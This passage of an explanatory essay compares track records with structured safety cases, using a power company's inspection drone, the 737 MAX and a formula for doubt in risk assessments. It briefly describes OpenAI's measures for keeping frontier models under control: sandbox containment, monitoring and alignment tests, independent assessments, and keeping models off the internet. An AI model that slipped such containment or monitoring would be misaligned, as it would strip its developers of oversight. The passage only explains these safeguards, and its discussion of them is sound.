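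For the flight over the busy road, the power company would have to argue that the drone holds its course, doesn't shed pieces in the air, and would come down away from traffic if it failed. The drone's log gives some evidence against the first claim and none for the last. Anyone writing out this argument would quickly notice these gaps, which are easy to miss when the record is summarized as "50 out of 50".

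Bishop and colleagues describe UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, under which developers update the safety case with what they learn from operation. A near miss can then undermine a particular step in the argument, even if the total number of successes keeps rising.

OpenAI has begun to apply the idea to AI models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue training their most advanced models by reinforcement learning. The paper's guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff run the training, and investigations of incidents of model misbehavior. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models become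 more complex in unexpected ways as their abilities grow.

OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify these guidelines when it published them. That November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections for each stage of a model's life. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. It tests their alignment and monitors them closely while its staff use them, and after release it guards against misuse and misalignment. The same month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This resembles ONR's second leg, although ONR is a public regulator and OpenAI arranged these assessments itself.

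Developers making a safety case for training have little or no track record to rely on, because the model that might cause harm doesn't exist yet. They can cite the behaviour of earlier models, but that evidence may not apply to the new one. The safety case therefore depends more on containment, such as keeping the model off the internet, which engineers can test regardless of what goals the model develops.

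### When the assessment itself is wrong

Careful assessments can also fail. American regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Its flight-control software could push the nose down repeatedly in response to a single faulty sensor, and Boeing had assumed in its assessment that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it quickly. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

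This is a serious objection to relying on assessments, but it isn't a reason to rely on track records instead. The 737 MAX had carried passengers for about 17 months before its first crash, so its early record had been reassuring too.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear accident as assessments that were badly wrong. They propose to include the possibility of such errors in the estimate of risk. Let L be the failure probability that the assessment claims, c the confidence that this claim is correct, and H the highest failure probability that seems credible if it isn't. Then:

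chance of an accident on the next flight ≤ c × L + (1 − c) × H

In their example, the claim is one accident in a billion flights. The assessor is 99% confident in that claim, and if it is wrong, the chance of an accident is at most one in 1,000 per flight. The upper limit on the risk is then about one in 100,000 per flight, or 10,000 times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. The table shows what would lower this limit.

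| Change to the example | Upper limit on the risk per flight |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
| The claim becomes a thousand times stricter | 1 in 100,000 |
| Confidence in the claim rises from 99% to 99.9% | 1 in a million |
| The assessor adds a weaker fallback claim | 1 in a million |

The fallback claim in the last row is that, even if the main claim is wrong, there is a 90% chance that the risk is no more than one in a million. A second, independent safety system might justify this claim. Bishop and colleagues recommend arguments with such fallbacks because a single mistake then weakens the conclusion less.

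Operation without accidents also lowers the upper limit on the accident risk per mission, because it gradually rules out the worst possibilities. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident in a claim of one accident in 100,000 missions and cannot put a limit on the risk if the claim is wrong. Before the first mission, the upper limit is 20%. After 1,000 missions without an accident, it is about one in 10,000. No finite number of missions would bring it down to the claimed one in 100,000. This is a reason to deploy in stages at first, when the least is known.

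The formula's weak point is the confidence figure, because 99% and 99.9% feel similar but lead to risks that differ tenfold. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much. Until someone does that for a given industry, the formula is more useful for showing where an argument is weak than for producing a reliable number.

### Reviewing the drone's log

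The power company should first split the results column in its log of 50 successes into three, recording whether the drone finished the inspection, what broke, and whether the drone stayed a safe distance from cables.

| Flights | Old entry | New entry |
|---|---|---|
| 38 clean successes | Success | Success, in the weather and places of those flights |
| 8 costly successes | Success | Inspection finished, aircraft damaged |
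| 4 near misses | Success | Inspection finished, safe distance lost |

The drone's record is then 50 out of 50 for finishing inspections, 42 out of 50 for avoiding damage and 46 out of 50 for keeping its distance. All four near misses count against the drone because the wind prevented a collision each time.

The company should next look for facts that the log leaves out. It should compare the log with purchase and battery-charging records to check that every launch is included. It should ask the pilots how often they cancelled a flight because of bad weather, since a drone that flies unattended may have nobody to make that decision. It also needs to know when each part broke, because a leg that falls off over a road could kill someone, while one that snaps on landing only needs to be repaired.

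The wind on each flight could matter most. Suppose weather records show gusts on ten of the 50 flights, and all four near misses happened on those ten. If gusts made no difference, there would be about a one in 1,100 chance of that happening. The company would have good reason to ground the drone on gusty days. It should still be cautious on calm days, because 40 calm flights without a near miss rule out only near-miss rates above about 7%.

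Operators can also use the wind records to choose the best test, which is flying in gusts. The earlier example assumed that a well-built drone drifts dangerously close to a cable on one flight in 100, and a badly built drone does so on one flight in ten. If this happens only in gusts, and a fifth of flights are gusty, the rates on gusty flights are 5% and 50%. A company that began 90% confident that its drone was well built should be only 4% confident after four near misses in ten gusty flights.

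If the company waits for more gusts on ordinary flights, it will need about 50 flights to encounter another ten. It could instead string a light, unpowered line across an empty field and fly the drone past it ten times in similar gusts. Pilots should count any dangerous drift as a failure, even if the drone misses the line.

| Result of ten gusty passes | Confidence that the drone is well built |
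|---|---|
| No dangerous drift | 96% |
| One | 58% |
| Two | 7% |

Based on its record, the drone has only about a 2.5% chance of making ten clean passes, so the company should expect it to do badly. If the line is missing from the drone's map, a few passes in still air beforehand would also show whether the drone detects cables or only follows stored routes. Even after a perfect result, the drone would still break something on 16% of its flights, so the company would need to find out where the pieces land before sending it over the road.
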